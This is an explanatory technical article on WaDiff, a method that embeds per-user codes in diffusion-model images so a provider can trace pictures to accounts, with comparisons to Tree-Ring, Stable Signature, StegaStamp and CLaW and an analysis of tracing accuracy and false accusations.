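# WaDiff: a watermark-conditioned diffusion model for tracing generated images to users

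## The tracing problem and the places where an image can be marked

WaDiff is a method for hiding a user's identification code in AI-generated pictures, so that the company running the generator can later trace a picture to the account that generated it. Rui Min, Sen Li, Hongyang Chen and Minhao Cheng presented it in *A Watermark-Conditioned Diffusion Model for IP Protection* at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision. They come from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Zhejiang Lab and Pennsylvania State University. A watermark here is a pattern too faint for people to notice but regular enough for software to read.

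A commercial provider lets people use its model only through an API, an interface that takes requests over the internet and returns finished images. Users have no access to the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. When a user registers, the provider assigns the account a user code, a string of 48 bits by default, and stores it in a registry. If the provider later wants to trace an image, it may have to work from a copy that someone has shrunk or recompressed. Min and colleagues intend tracing to help find the account behind a deepfake and to support a legitimate user whose picture someone else has copied.

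Suppose a newspaper receives a photograph of a mayor pocketing an envelope of cash and asks the provider of an image generator about it. Detection means deciding whether the provider's model made the picture. If it did, the newspaper can drop the story, and for this purpose every image the model makes could carry the same mark. Tracing means deciding which registered user made the picture, which requires a different mark for each user.

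Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) made the same distinction in *The Stable Signature*, using a provider named Alice and many users all named Bob. If Alice gets detection wrong, she flags a genuine photograph as synthetic or misses a synthetic one. If she gets tracing wrong, she may falsely accuse a Bob who did not generate the image. Tracing is difficult because edits corrupt some of the bits, and the provider has to match the damaged code against a registry that may hold a million entries. The number of available codes is not a problem, since 48 bits allow about 281 trillion different strings.

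A provider could also try to do without a mark. Forensic detectors look for traces that generators leave in images by accident. In 2023, the best detector that Fernandez and colleagues knew of caught half of all generated images while wrongly flagging about one real image in a hundred. It could not have told users apart, because two accounts on the same model leave the same traces. Alternatively, the provider could store a fingerprint, a short numerical summary, of every image it returns, and look up suspect images in that database. Fernandez's doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), notes that editing an image shifts its fingerprint, and that at scale the database becomes cumbersome and allows only approximate search. Storing fingerprints is still a serious option for a provider that handles every request itself, and Min and colleagues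 do not compare WaDiff with it.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

WaDiff works on diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove it over many steps. To train one, researchers first run the process in the other direction. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a real image and add a little Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) to every pixel, a thousand times over, until nothing recognisable is left. Gaussian noise on top of Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise, so a single formula can replace the whole chain and jump straight to any step *t*:

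$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $x_t$ is the same image after *t* steps of noising, and $\epsilon$ is a grid of Gaussian noise the same size as the image. $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the clean image remains in $x_t$. The noise schedule sets the variance $\beta_s$ of the noise added at each step *s*, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $(1-\beta_s)$ over all steps up to *t*.

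Ho and colleagues increase $\beta$ linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With this schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.95 at step 100 and the noise has a weight of about 0.32. By step 500, the image's weight is 0.28 and the noise's is 0.96. At step 1,000, the image's weight is below 0.01.

The model learns through its denoiser, a network that receives $x_t$ and the step number and predicts $\epsilon$. In training, the software picks an image, a step and some noise at random, builds $x_t$ with the formula, and adjusts the denoiser to reduce the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. To generate a new image, the software starts with a grid of pure noise. At each step down to zero, it subtracts part of the noise that the denoiser predicts and adds a small amount of new noise. Substituting the denoiser's prediction for $\epsilon$ in the formula and solving for $x_0$ gives a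 rough estimate of the finished image from any intermediate step. WaDiff uses this estimate in training.

*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced DDIM, a sampler that generates images 10 to 50 times faster with the same kind of trained model. DDIM can leave out the fresh noise at each step, so that the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the image. Without that randomness, the process can also be run backwards, at least approximately, to estimate the starting noise from an image. This is called inversion.

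Denoising every pixel of a large picture many times takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced this in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* by working with smaller representations of images. An encoder shrinks each training image into a latent, a compact grid of numbers that leaves out detail viewers would not miss. With a shrinking factor of 8, a 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid. The model noises and denoises these latents, so $x_0$ and $x_t$ in the formula stand for latents, and an image decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in one pass. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, works this way. Pixel-space models have no image decoder because their last denoising step produces the picture. Min and colleagues built WaDiff for both kinds, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a pixel-space model trained on the ImageNet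 photograph collection.

### After generation

The oldest approach, post-hoc watermarking, marks an image after it has been generated, without changing the generator. DwtDct is a traditional example, named after the two transforms it uses. The discrete wavelet transform splits the image into a coarse version and layers of finer detail. The discrete cosine transform then rewrites each small block as a sum of wave patterns, with a coefficient for the strength of each.

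The open-source library *invisible-watermark* implements the method by writing a bit into the largest coefficient of a block, excluding the one that records the block's average. It then reverses both transforms to produce an ordinary image. To read the mark, the library repeats the transforms and inspects the coefficients, without needing the unmarked original. The supplement to *The Stable Signature* notes that Stable Diffusion's own code uses this library.

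Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019), in *StegaStamp*, replaced such hand-made rules with a pair of neural networks to hide web links in printed photographs so that a phone camera could read them. The encoder takes an image and a string of 100 bits and outputs a residual, a faint layer of colour changes that the software adds to the image. During training, the software randomly distorts the marked image with a tilted perspective, blur, colour shifts, noise and JPEG compression, then passes it to a watermark reader, the network that recovers the hidden bits. The two networks train together, with one penalty for wrong bits and others for visible changes, until the watermark reader can recover the bits despite the distortions. Min and colleagues train a similar pair for WaDiff, then discard the encoder and keep the watermark reader.

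### In the starting noise

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) adds the mark before generation begins. The provider takes the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which expresses it as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and overwrites part of the result with a key pattern of concentric rings. It then reverses the transform and generates the image as usual. The model needs no retraining, and the pattern influences every later step. To check a suspect image, the provider runs inversion to estimate the starting noise, takes the Fourier transform again and measures how closely the result matches the key.

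Tracing an image with Tree-Ring requires inversion, which takes many passes through the denoiser for each suspect image. Min and colleagues count this against the method. Different keys also produce different starting noise, so two users with the same prompt and random seed get visibly different pictures. The original design uses the rings to recognise a key and does not encode a string of bits, and the Tree-Ring paper gives no settings for a system with many users.

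Later methods in this family do carry messages. *WaveMark* (2026) copies each bit several times, scrambles the copies with a secret key and scatters them over a wavelet transform of the starting noise. Each copy occupies four values, and the method sets their alignment with a secret direction to zero for one value of the bit and to a fixed amount α for the other. Reading the message still depends on inversion, but the software runs it with an empty prompt, so it does not need the original one. It then compares each alignment with α/2 and takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit.

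### In the image decoder

Stable Signature, the method of Fernandez and colleagues, marks the image decoder of a latent model. It begins much as StegaStamp does, with an encoder and a watermark reader that train together on distorted images. The researchers then discard the encoder and freeze the watermark reader, after correcting its outputs so that unmarked photographs yield bits resembling coin flips. (Alice needs this to work out how often a chance match will occur.)

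Next they choose one code and fine-tune the image decoder, continuing its training so that the frozen watermark reader can recover the code from every image and the images still look like those from the original decoder. This takes 100 iterations on fewer than 500 images, about a minute on a single graphics processor. They leave the denoiser unchanged. Anyone who runs the altered decoder gets marked images, because there is no separate marking step to skip. Reading the code takes one pass through the watermark reader.

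The fine-tuning fixes the code permanently, so telling users apart requires a separate image decoder for each one. This suits the case Fernandez and colleagues considered, in which a provider gives each user a copy of its model. It works less well for a single model behind an API.

### In the denoiser

WaDiff puts the mark in the denoiser, the network that generates the image. Denoisers already accept extra inputs. In a text-to-image model, for example, the prompt goes in alongside the noisy latent and steers each prediction. WaDiff adds the user's code as another input. A small layer spreads the code's 48 bits over a grid of extra channels, and the software stacks these onto the noisy image or latent before the denoiser receives it. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model so that a fixed watermark reader can recover the code from the finished image. One network serves every user, so the provider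 can add a user by registering a new code and feeding it to the model.

Min and colleagues justify this partly by how easy it is to disable a post-hoc watermark. The watermark is added by a separate module, so anyone who has the program can switch it off. In the open release of Stable Diffusion, according to their conference slides, this takes commenting out a single line of code.

The argument holds only if the model leaks or the provider later publishes it, because in the paper's scenario nobody outside the provider has the program. A user who can only send prompts to an API cannot comment out any code, so for that user StegaStamp on the provider's server is as unavoidable as WaDiff.

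In that case WaDiff has its own weakness, because the user code is an input and a thief with the weights could enter another user's code to frame them. Fernandez's thesis separates marks that sit in a model's weights, which allow open release, from marks that depend on how someone runs the generation. It puts image decoders that take the message as an input in the second group, and WaDiff seems to belong there too. Min and colleagues maintain that their mark is hard to attack directly, even for someone with full access. They may well be right about removing the mark, but substituting a different code is easier.

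Min and colleagues object that Stable Signature scales poorly. Training a million image decoders at a minute each would take one graphics processor about 700 days, though a large provider could manage this by using many at once. Storing a million decoders and loading the right one for each request is the bigger problem. But both problems come from training a new decoder for every code, which marking images in the decoder does not require. Min and colleagues cite a 2023 method that builds a message matrix into the image decoder so that one network can carry many codes, and Fernandez lists two from 2024 that use an adapter to feed the message in. Min and colleagues also raise a stronger objection, that a pixel-space model has no image decoder to mark, whereas every diffusion model has a denoiser.

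## How WaDiff is trained and how it marks an image

Min and colleagues first train a network to read watermarks. Once it works, they train the diffusion model to hide a code, using the reader to check whether the code is there.

### Training the watermark reader

The watermark reader trains alongside an encoder, much as in StegaStamp. For Stable Diffusion, Min and colleagues use 5,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday scenes, resized to 512 × 512 pixels. For the ImageNet model they use 5,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256. Over 300 epochs (passes through all 5,000 photographs), training reduces the sum

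$$\mathcal{L}_{BCE}\big(D(f(x+\delta)),\,w\big)+\gamma\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $w$ the 48-bit code, $\delta$ the faint residual that the encoder adds, $f$ a randomly chosen edit and $D$ the watermark reader. The first term is the binary cross-entropy, which shrinks as the reader assigns higher probabilities to the correct bits. The second term penalises strong residuals, with a weight $\gamma$ of 20.

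The edits are blur, colour changes, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. Min and colleagues added them after finding that a watermark reader trained without them was sensitive to resizing and compression, although they did not include resizing. They then froze the watermark reader. Because they discarded the encoder, they prioritised reliable reading over how the encoder's pictures looked.

Min and colleagues also tried updating the watermark reader and the diffusion model together. They report on their conference slides, without giving figures, that freezing the reader worked better. The later fine-tuning of the diffusion model includes no edits, so the finished mark's resistance to blur or compression must come largely from what the reader learned at this stage.

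### Giving the denoiser the code

Stable Diffusion's denoiser normally receives a latent with four channels, each a 64 × 64 grid of numbers. WaDiff adds one or more channels of the same size, which a linear layer produces by multiplying the 48-bit user code by a table of learned weights. WaDiff also widens the denoiser's first layer to accept these channels along with the latent. Each extra channel needs 48 × 4,096 weights, or about 197,000. In the ImageNet model, which works on full 256 × 256 pictures, each extra channel needs about 3.1 million.

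In both models, the first block of the denoiser is a single convolution, which computes each output as a weighted sum over a small patch of all its input channels. This sum is the total of a part from the noisy latent and a part from the code, so stacking the channels is equivalent to adding a fixed pattern to the first layer's output. The pattern is the same for every image a given user makes, and any adjustment of the mark to a particular image happens deeper in the network.

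WaDiff leaves those deeper layers alone. Fine-tuning changes only the linear layer and the first block, which saves time and memory.

### Fine-tuning with two losses

The obvious way to train would be to generate a complete image with a user code, read the code back and correct the errors. But generating one image takes 50 passes through the denoiser by default, and training would have to trace each error back through all of them. Min and colleagues use a shortcut. They add noise to a training image up to a random step $t$, run the denoiser once with the code attached, and solve the noising formula for the clean image:

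$$x_{0,i}^{t}=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_{t,i})}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\hat x_{t,i}$ is the noisy input with user *i*'s extra channels attached, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise the altered denoiser predicts. In Stable Diffusion the result is a latent, so the frozen image decoder turns it into pixels before it goes to the watermark reader. The message loss $L_m$ penalises wrong bits in the watermark reader's output.

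This loss alone doesn't limit how much the denoiser can damage the picture. Min and colleagues therefore run the original denoiser on the same noisy latent and add a consistency loss $L_c$, the mean squared difference between the two predictions. For the ImageNet model, they got better pictures by comparing the one-step estimates instead. They pass both estimates through the first 23 layers of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and penalise differences between the outputs.

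The two losses pull against each other, because a denoiser that matched the original exactly would leave no mark. A weight $\eta$ sets the balance. The full objective also has a threshold $\tau$, above which the null code replaces the user code and the message loss drops out:

$$L=\begin{cases}L_c\big(\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_{t,i}),\,\epsilon_{ori}(x_t)\big)+\eta\,L_m\big(D(x_{0,i}^{t}),\,w_i\big) & \text{if } t\le\tau\\[4pt] L_c\big(\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_{t,null}),\,\epsilon_{ori}(x_t)\big) & \text{if } t>\tau\end{cases}$$

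For Stable Diffusion, WaDiff trains for 40 epochs on 5,000 captioned images, or 200,000 passes. Fernandez uses 100 batches of four images to train each Stable Signature code, so training WaDiff takes about as many passes as training 500 codes. Each WaDiff pass also takes more compute, since it runs two denoisers as well as the image decoder. The number of users above which WaDiff takes less compute to train than Stable Signature is therefore higher than 500, but far below a million.

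That saving depends on the model working with codes that were not used in training, which it evidently does. Min and colleagues test WaDiff with users drawn from pools of up to a million codes, and 200,000 passes cannot have covered most of those. The linear layer probably makes this possible, because its output for any code is a sum of separate contributions from the 48 bits. A new user's code is therefore a new combination of parts already used in training.

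### Why the user code enters late

The threshold exists because the one-step estimate gets worse as the noise increases. The formula multiplies any error in the denoiser's prediction by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. This factor is about 1.7 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$ and about 10 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$. On the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, those two values fall near steps 365 and 675, and by step 1,000 the factor exceeds 100. The watermark reader was trained on photographs with moderate edits, so it can recover little from a badly distorted estimate.

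Min and colleagues experimentally set the threshold at step 500 for Stable Diffusion and step 400 for the ImageNet model. Stable Diffusion adds noise more gradually than the schedule of Ho and colleagues, so its factor at step 500 is only about 1.6. The ImageNet model's factor at step 400 is about 2, so the two thresholds are at similar noise levels.

| Setting | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ImageNet 256 × 256 |
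|---|---|---|
| Threshold τ, out of 1,000 steps | 500 | 400 |
| Weight η of the message loss | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Epochs over 5,000 images | 40 | 25 |
| What the consistency loss compares | Predicted noise | One-step estimates, through VGG-16 |
| Sampling steps with the user code, out of 50 | About 25 | About 20 |

(The two values of η are not comparable, since they weigh the message loss against different consistency losses.)

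Generation follows the same division. The software feeds in the null code during the early, noisy steps, then switches to the user code once $t$ falls to $\tau$. With Stable Diffusion and 50 sampling steps, it uses each code for roughly 25 steps.

As a result, two users who send the same prompt with the same random seed have identical latents for the first half of the process. Their pictures start to differ only when the broad layout is largely settled. *CLaW* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar idea further and adds the code only in the last tenth of sampling.

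### What changes when the settings change

Min and colleagues varied the main training settings on the ImageNet model. They measured image quality in two ways, as well as tracing accuracy, which is the share of test images that the system assigns to the right user. Their plots rescale both quality measures so that the worst and best settings in each experiment sit at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 1. The plots therefore show whether quality rises or falls, but they make a trivial difference look as large as a serious one.

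They tried thresholds from 200 to 1,000. Lowering $\tau$ reduced tracing accuracy, while raising it improved tracing but made pictures with different codes less alike. The improvement is somewhat at odds with the argument from noisy estimates, which suggests that high thresholds should cause trouble in training. Perhaps the model still learned something from the noisy estimates, or perhaps the user code simply had more sampling steps in which to affect the image. Either way, the main benefit of keeping the threshold low on this model seems to be that different users' pictures look more alike.

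A larger $\eta$ had the expected effect over the range from 0.1 to 1, improving tracing and lowering image quality.

Min and colleagues tested codes of 24 to 80 bits and found that halving the default length of 48 bits lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points among a million users. There are only about 16.8 million different 24-bit codes, so when a million are in use, an average user's code differs from one or two others by a single bit. To keep accuracy this high, the watermark reader must recover nearly all the codes without any error, at least from unedited images. Min and colleagues suggest longer codes for a provider that wants more protection against damaged bits, since the extra length adds little computation.

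Min and colleagues compared fine-tuning only the first block of the denoiser with fine-tuning all the input blocks, the input and middle blocks, and the entire denoiser. Fine-tuning the first block alone allowed them to trace images about as well as fine-tuning more blocks, which supports their decision to train so little of the network. Fine-tuning the entire denoiser lowered image quality. In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, they wrote that the resulting images deviated from their original structure.

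Some providers let users choose generation settings such as the guidance scale, which controls how closely Stable Diffusion follows the prompt. Min and colleagues tested values from 5 to 20 and called the effect on the mark negligible. That is fair for ten thousand users, where tracing accuracy stayed between 96.9% and 98.2%. The effect was larger among a million users, where accuracy fell from 93.9% at a scale of 10 to 89.3% at a scale of 20.

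The choice of sampler made less difference. Among a million users, the default DDIM sampler with 50 steps gave 93.4%. PLMS, another common sampler, gave 93.3%, and the faster DPM-Solver gave 92.4% with 15 steps.

Cutting DDIM to 10 steps raised Stable Diffusion's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average, even though only about five of those steps carry the user code. Min and colleagues suggest that such a short run leaves flaws in the image that can hide the mark. Alternatively, a short run may help because it is more like training, in which the model jumps to the clean image in one step. DPM-Solver also takes few steps but is designed to produce clean images with them, and it did not raise accuracy, which favours Min and colleagues' explanation.

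### What the mark does to the picture

Min and colleagues assess image quality partly with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network extracts features from a large set of generated images and a large set of real photographs. FID measures the statistical distance between the two sets of features, so a lower score is better. WaDiff raised FID by 0.41 for Stable Diffusion and by 0.08 for the ImageNet model.

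These are small changes. StegaStamp raised the same scores by 0.27 and 0.11, while DwtDct, which only adds a mark to finished pictures, lowered them by 0.36 and 0.05. DwtDct is unlikely to have made the pictures better, so differences of a few tenths probably mean little in either direction.

The second measure is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. Min and colleagues generated five images with different codes from each of 200 samples of starting noise, then compared every pair within each group. WaDiff averaged 0.999 on Stable Diffusion and 0.997 on the ImageNet model. The two versions of Tree-Ring that they adapted for many users scored between 0.46 and 0.65 because each key produces a different picture.

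The SSIM of 0.999 was measured between watermarked images made for different users, so it shows how similar those images are to each other, not how little the mark changes them. If WaDiff moved a tree from the left of the scene to the right for every user, the score would not change. Such a shared shift is quite possible, because during the noisy steps all users' images pass through the same slightly altered denoiser with the same null code. FID would not reveal it either, since an image with the tree on the right is just as realistic.

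Min and colleagues did not publish a direct comparison of WaDiff's images with unmarked ones. They show example pictures and describe the differences from the original model's output as slight. A simple test would be to run both models with the same prompts and starting noise, then compute SSIM between their outputs. A changed layout may not matter much to ordinary users, who never see the unmarked version, but it would matter to someone who had saved a prompt and seed and expected the same picture after the provider switched to WaDiff.

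A provider could also avoid altering the model. In *WMAdapter*, Ci, Song and colleagues (2025) attach an extra network to a latent diffusion model and leave the model's own components unchanged. They credit this design with producing sharp images. The adapter fits the mark to the content of each image, and further fine-tuning suppresses visible artefacts.

### Reproducing WaDiff and moving it to newer models

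Min and colleagues ran their experiments on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. They do not give the batch size or the number of extra channels in the paper, so anyone repeating the work has to look for them in the code.

The public repository covers the whole procedure for the ImageNet model, with scripts to train the watermark reader, fine-tune the denoiser, generate images and trace them. Users have to supply the training photographs and download the original diffusion model themselves. In the README, Min and colleagues describe the code for Stable Diffusion, which is much closer to what a commercial provider would run, as unfinished. Unless they have since added it, a developer would have to write it from the paper's description.

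Newer image generators pose a larger problem because WaDiff fine-tunes the "first input block" of a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input through a series of blocks and then expands it again. Both models in the paper use this design. Researchers still build on U-Nets, as in *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026), but Song, Yu and colleagues test CLaW on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which use transformers that cut the latent into patches and process them together.

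A transformer also has a first layer that takes in the latent, so a developer could probably attach the extra channels there. The formula for the one-step estimate would also need to be replaced, because these models predict a mixture of noise and image instead of the noise alone. Min and colleagues tested neither change, and their finding that one small block is enough may not hold for these models.

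The fine-tuning does not transfer, even between similar models. Nguyen-Le, Tran and colleagues (2026) object in *Transferable Multi-Bit Watermarking Across Frozen Diffusion Models via Latent Consistency Bridges* that such methods tie the watermark to one checkpoint, a saved set of weights. A provider that replaced its model could keep the watermark reader, which works on ordinary pixels, but would have to retrain the linear layer and the first block.

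## Tracing an image to a user, compared with Tree-Ring and Stable Signature

To trace an image, the provider passes it through the watermark reader, which outputs 48 bits. Software then counts how many of those bits match each code in the registry and picks the user with the highest count. If the reading from the picture of the mayor matched one account's code in 46 places and no other code in more than 40, the provider would suspect that account's user. The reader runs once per image, and comparing 48 bits with a million codes takes an ordinary computer well under a second.

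Min and colleagues use the same count for detection, and conclude that their model made the image if the share of matching bits is above a threshold. Their tracing rule has no threshold, so it always returns a user.

### Accuracy on unedited images

Min and colleagues created registries of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million users. From each, they picked 1,000 users at random, generated five images per user and measured how many of the 5,000 images the software assigned to the right user. The remaining users generated no images, but their codes were in the registry, so the software could assign an image to one of them by mistake.

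| Users in the registry | WaDiff, Stable Diffusion | WaDiff, ImageNet model | StegaStamp, Stable Diffusion | DwtDct, Stable Diffusion | Typical distance to the nearest other code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98.20% | 99.68% | 99.98% | 76.30% | 11 bits |
| 100,000 | 96.76% | 99.38% | 99.98% | 74.70% | 9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 93.44% | 98.78% | 99.96% | 72.90% | 8 bits |

With a million users, WaDiff's tracing accuracy on Stable Diffusion is 93.44%, so it attributes 328 of 5,000 images to the wrong user, compared with two for StegaStamp. Min and colleagues call a direct comparison inappropriate because StegaStamp is a post-hoc method, and adding a watermark to a finished image is easier. But for a provider that keeps its model on its own servers, StegaStamp is the more accurate choice for unedited images.

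Adding users to the registry doesn't change the errors the watermark reader makes, but it brings the nearest other user's code closer to the correct one. Two random 48-bit codes differ in 24 bits on average, but when a million codes are in use, the one closest to a given user's code typically differs from it in only 8.

If two codes differ in 8 places, three wrong bits can never bring a reading closer to the wrong code than to the right one. Four can produce a tie, but only if all four fall among those 8 places, which is unlikely. With a million random codes, a reading with six wrong bits still leads to the right account at least 95% of the time, while one with nine almost never does. With ten thousand users, even a reading with nine wrong bits leads to the right account more than 90% of the time. The fall from 98.2% to 93.4% therefore suggests that about one Stable Diffusion image in twenty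 gives a reading with roughly eight to ten wrong bits.

A provider can choose users' codes to make tracing more accurate instead of assigning them at random. In *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on the rate of correct tracing, which rises as a user's code differs more from the most similar code held by another user. They therefore look for the code least like the existing ones for each new user, with an approximate search because an exact one would take too long. With StegaStamp and two other watermarks, they report nearly perfect tracing of unedited images for services with as many as 100 million users. WaDiff could use codes chosen this way, since it accepts any string of 48 bits.

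### False accusations

The software matches every image to a registered user, so each of those 328 errors is a false accusation against another customer. It would also match a genuine photograph, or a picture from another company's generator, to a user. The 48 bits read from such an image would be meaningless, but in a registry of a million users, the best match would typically agree with about 40 of those bits. The test gives no estimate of this second kind of false accusation, because every image in it came from a registered user.

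The provider therefore needs a threshold for tracing as well. If the bits read from an outside image are like coin flips, the chance $p_k$ that at least $k$ of them agree with one particular code, and the chance $P_N$ that this happens for at least one of $N$ codes, are

$$p_k=\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{j=k}^{48}\binom{48}{j},\qquad P_N=1-(1-p_k)^N$$

| Matching bits required | Chance for one code | For any of 10,000 codes | For any of 1,000,000 codes |
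|---|---|---|---|
| 41 of 48 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3% | 27% |
| 42 of 48 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 43 of 48 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| 44 of 48 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0008% | 0.08% |
| 45 of 48 | 6.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00007% | 0.007% |

A given code has less than one chance in three million of reaching 41 matches by accident, but with a million codes, the chance that at least one does is much higher. If newspapers sent the provider 10,000 genuine photographs, it would wrongly accuse a customer over about 2,700 of them if it required 41 matches, and over about eight if it required 44. The higher threshold also helps protect customers from being accused over each other's images, because a badly misread code is no closer to a stranger's code than an unrelated photograph would be.

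The calculation is right for any single image as long as the codes are random, but it doesn't show which users get accused. Fernandez and colleagues found that, before they corrected their watermark reader, one of its bits came out as 1 for 95% of unmarked images. After the correction, the most lopsided bit averaged 0.68. Min and colleagues report no such correction for WaDiff. If many of WaDiff's bits are lopsided, unmarked photographs will tend to give similar readings, and the accusations will fall repeatedly on the few users whose codes resemble those readings.

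### What the detection results add

To test detection, Min and colleagues compared 5,000 marked images with 5,000 unmarked ones from the original diffusion model. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random marked image scores higher than a random unmarked one, was 0.999 for Stable Diffusion and 1.000 for the ImageNet model.

The WaDiff paper also reports precision, the share of flagged images that were actually watermarked. For Stable Diffusion, precision was 0.982 when at least 65% of the bits (32) had to match and 0.997 when at least 70% (34) had to match. The paper does not state whether each image was compared with one code or with the whole registry, but the figures strongly suggest one code. An unmarked image has a 1.5% chance of matching a single code in at least 32 bits and a 0.3% chance of matching it in at least 34. Given the number of marked images detected, these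 rates would give precisions of 0.986 and 0.997.

With a million codes, an unmarked image would match more than 14,000 of them in at least 32 places. The software would therefore flag every unmarked image, and precision would drop to about 0.5.

If this inference is right, the detection test was easier than detection would be for a WaDiff provider. Each user has a different code, so a provider that doesn't know who made an image has to search the whole registry even to decide whether its own model generated it.

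The same experiment shows how many marked images a strict threshold would miss. For Stable Diffusion, 2.2% had fewer than 37 matching bits, 4.9% had fewer than 39 and 10.2% had fewer than 41, so the share roughly doubles with every two extra bits. If that continued, a provider requiring 43 matches would fail to trace about a fifth of its own unedited images, and one requiring 44 would miss more. A provider therefore could not achieve the 93.44% among a million users while keeping the risk of accusing outsiders low. The ImageNet model does much better, with only 1.7% of its images below 41 matches.

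Longer codes would make false matches less likely. In an 80-bit code, 68 matches is about the same share of the bits as 41 of 48, but an outside image has only about a 0.006% chance of matching that many bits for any of a million users. Min and colleagues trained an 80-bit version of the ImageNet model, so longer codes may well be practical if the watermark reader still recovers as large a share of the bits.

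The provider could also search fewer accounts. Jiang and colleagues suggest excluding users the provider has verified as trustworthy, or using evidence such as IP addresses to identify likely culprits. Spacing the codes further apart does little to prevent false matches with outside images, because each code still matches the same share of all possible readings.

### A test with outside images

Song and colleagues directly measured the risk to a million registered users, using their own method, CLaW. Much like StegaStamp, CLaW trains an encoder and a watermark reader together, but its encoder turns the user code into a residual for the latent instead of the pixels. CLaW adds this residual with growing strength during the last tenth of sampling and leaves the diffusion model unchanged.

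At intervals, the software also decodes the unfinished latent into a preview image and checks how confidently the watermark reader recovers the code. If the confidence is too low, the software strengthens the residual for the next steps, up to a fixed limit. WaDiff has no comparable check, so it outputs an image even when the watermark has embedded poorly.

With a million users, CLaW traced 99.8% of 1,000 unedited images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and all 1,000 from FLUX.1. RivaGAN, a post-hoc method from 2019, traced 98.7% and 99.7%, which suggests that unedited images are not a very demanding test. Song and colleagues did not include WaDiff in this comparison.

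For the test with outside images, they chose the threshold using 6,000 unmarked images, a mix of photographs and Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, then applied it to another 6,000. When 44 matches were required, CLaW wrongly named a user for 0.05% of the unmarked images, averaged over five runs, and correctly traced 98.5% of 1,000 marked ones. Requiring 45 matches lowered these figures to 0.01% and 97.3%.

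In a set of 6,000 images, 0.05% is three images. The coin-flip calculation predicts four or five false accusations at 44 matches and fewer than one at 45, which agrees with the measurements about as well as such small numbers allow. More strikingly, CLaW gave up little accuracy for this protection, whereas WaDiff misses a tenth of its Stable Diffusion images even at the looser threshold of 41. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and images, but the gap is large.

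### Tree-Ring

In tests by Min and colleagues, Tree-Ring detected watermarked images almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.999, but it could rarely trace them to the right user. Its best tracing accuracy was 0.04% among 10,000 users, or two of 5,000 images. With more users, it traced none correctly.

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* leaves open how many keys the method could support, so these results come from two multi-user versions that Min and colleagues built. In one, each user's key is a random Gaussian pattern. In the other, it is ten rings, each with its own random value. To trace an image, Min and colleagues estimate its starting noise by inversion and look for the closest key. *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (2025) tests Tree-Ring with the same kind of search, so at least the matching procedure is normal.

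Min and colleagues suggest that the failure occurs because inversion recovers the starting noise only roughly and the keys can take any value on a continuous scale. Two users' rings may therefore differ by less than the error from inversion.

*RingID* (Ci, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness with far fewer keys. Tree-Ring identified the right key for 79% of unedited images with 32 keys, 45% with 128 and 20% with 2,048.

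They traced part of the problem to how Tree-Ring writes the key. Reversing the Fourier transform produces imaginary numbers, which the denoiser cannot accept, so Tree-Ring discards them. This damages the ring pattern, but it also reduces the average distance between the recovered pattern and the key, by about 13% in a simplified calculation. The shift makes marked images easier to tell from unmarked ones, so the method looks better in detection tests. It doesn't help with tracing, because images with different keys all shift in the same way.

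RingID arranges the rings so that reversing the transform leaves no imaginary part to discard. It also limits each ring to two values, far enough apart to survive a rough inversion, so 11 rings give 2¹¹ = 2,048 keys. A Gaussian pattern in another channel of the latent provides a second way to recognise the key. With these changes, Ci and colleagues matched every unedited image to the correct key out of 2,048.

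They also tried the Gaussian pattern without rings, and it too identified every unedited image. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.04% that Min and colleagues got from their own Gaussian version, even given their larger registry and different release of Stable Diffusion. Their near-zero scores are probably due more to the particular versions they built than to any limit on marks in the starting noise.

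Still, nobody has shown that RingID works for a million users. Ci and colleagues tested up to 32,768 keys. A million keys would take 20 rings, and they warn that too many rings make the watermark less robust and the images worse.

### Stable Signature

Min and colleagues did not compare WaDiff with Stable Signature in their experiments. They cite Stable Signature's different setting, in which users receive copies of the model, and the resources needed to train an image decoder for each user. The training would hardly have prevented a test. Only 1,000 users generated images in their experiments, and at a minute per decoder, their eight graphics processors could have trained 1,000 decoders in about two hours.

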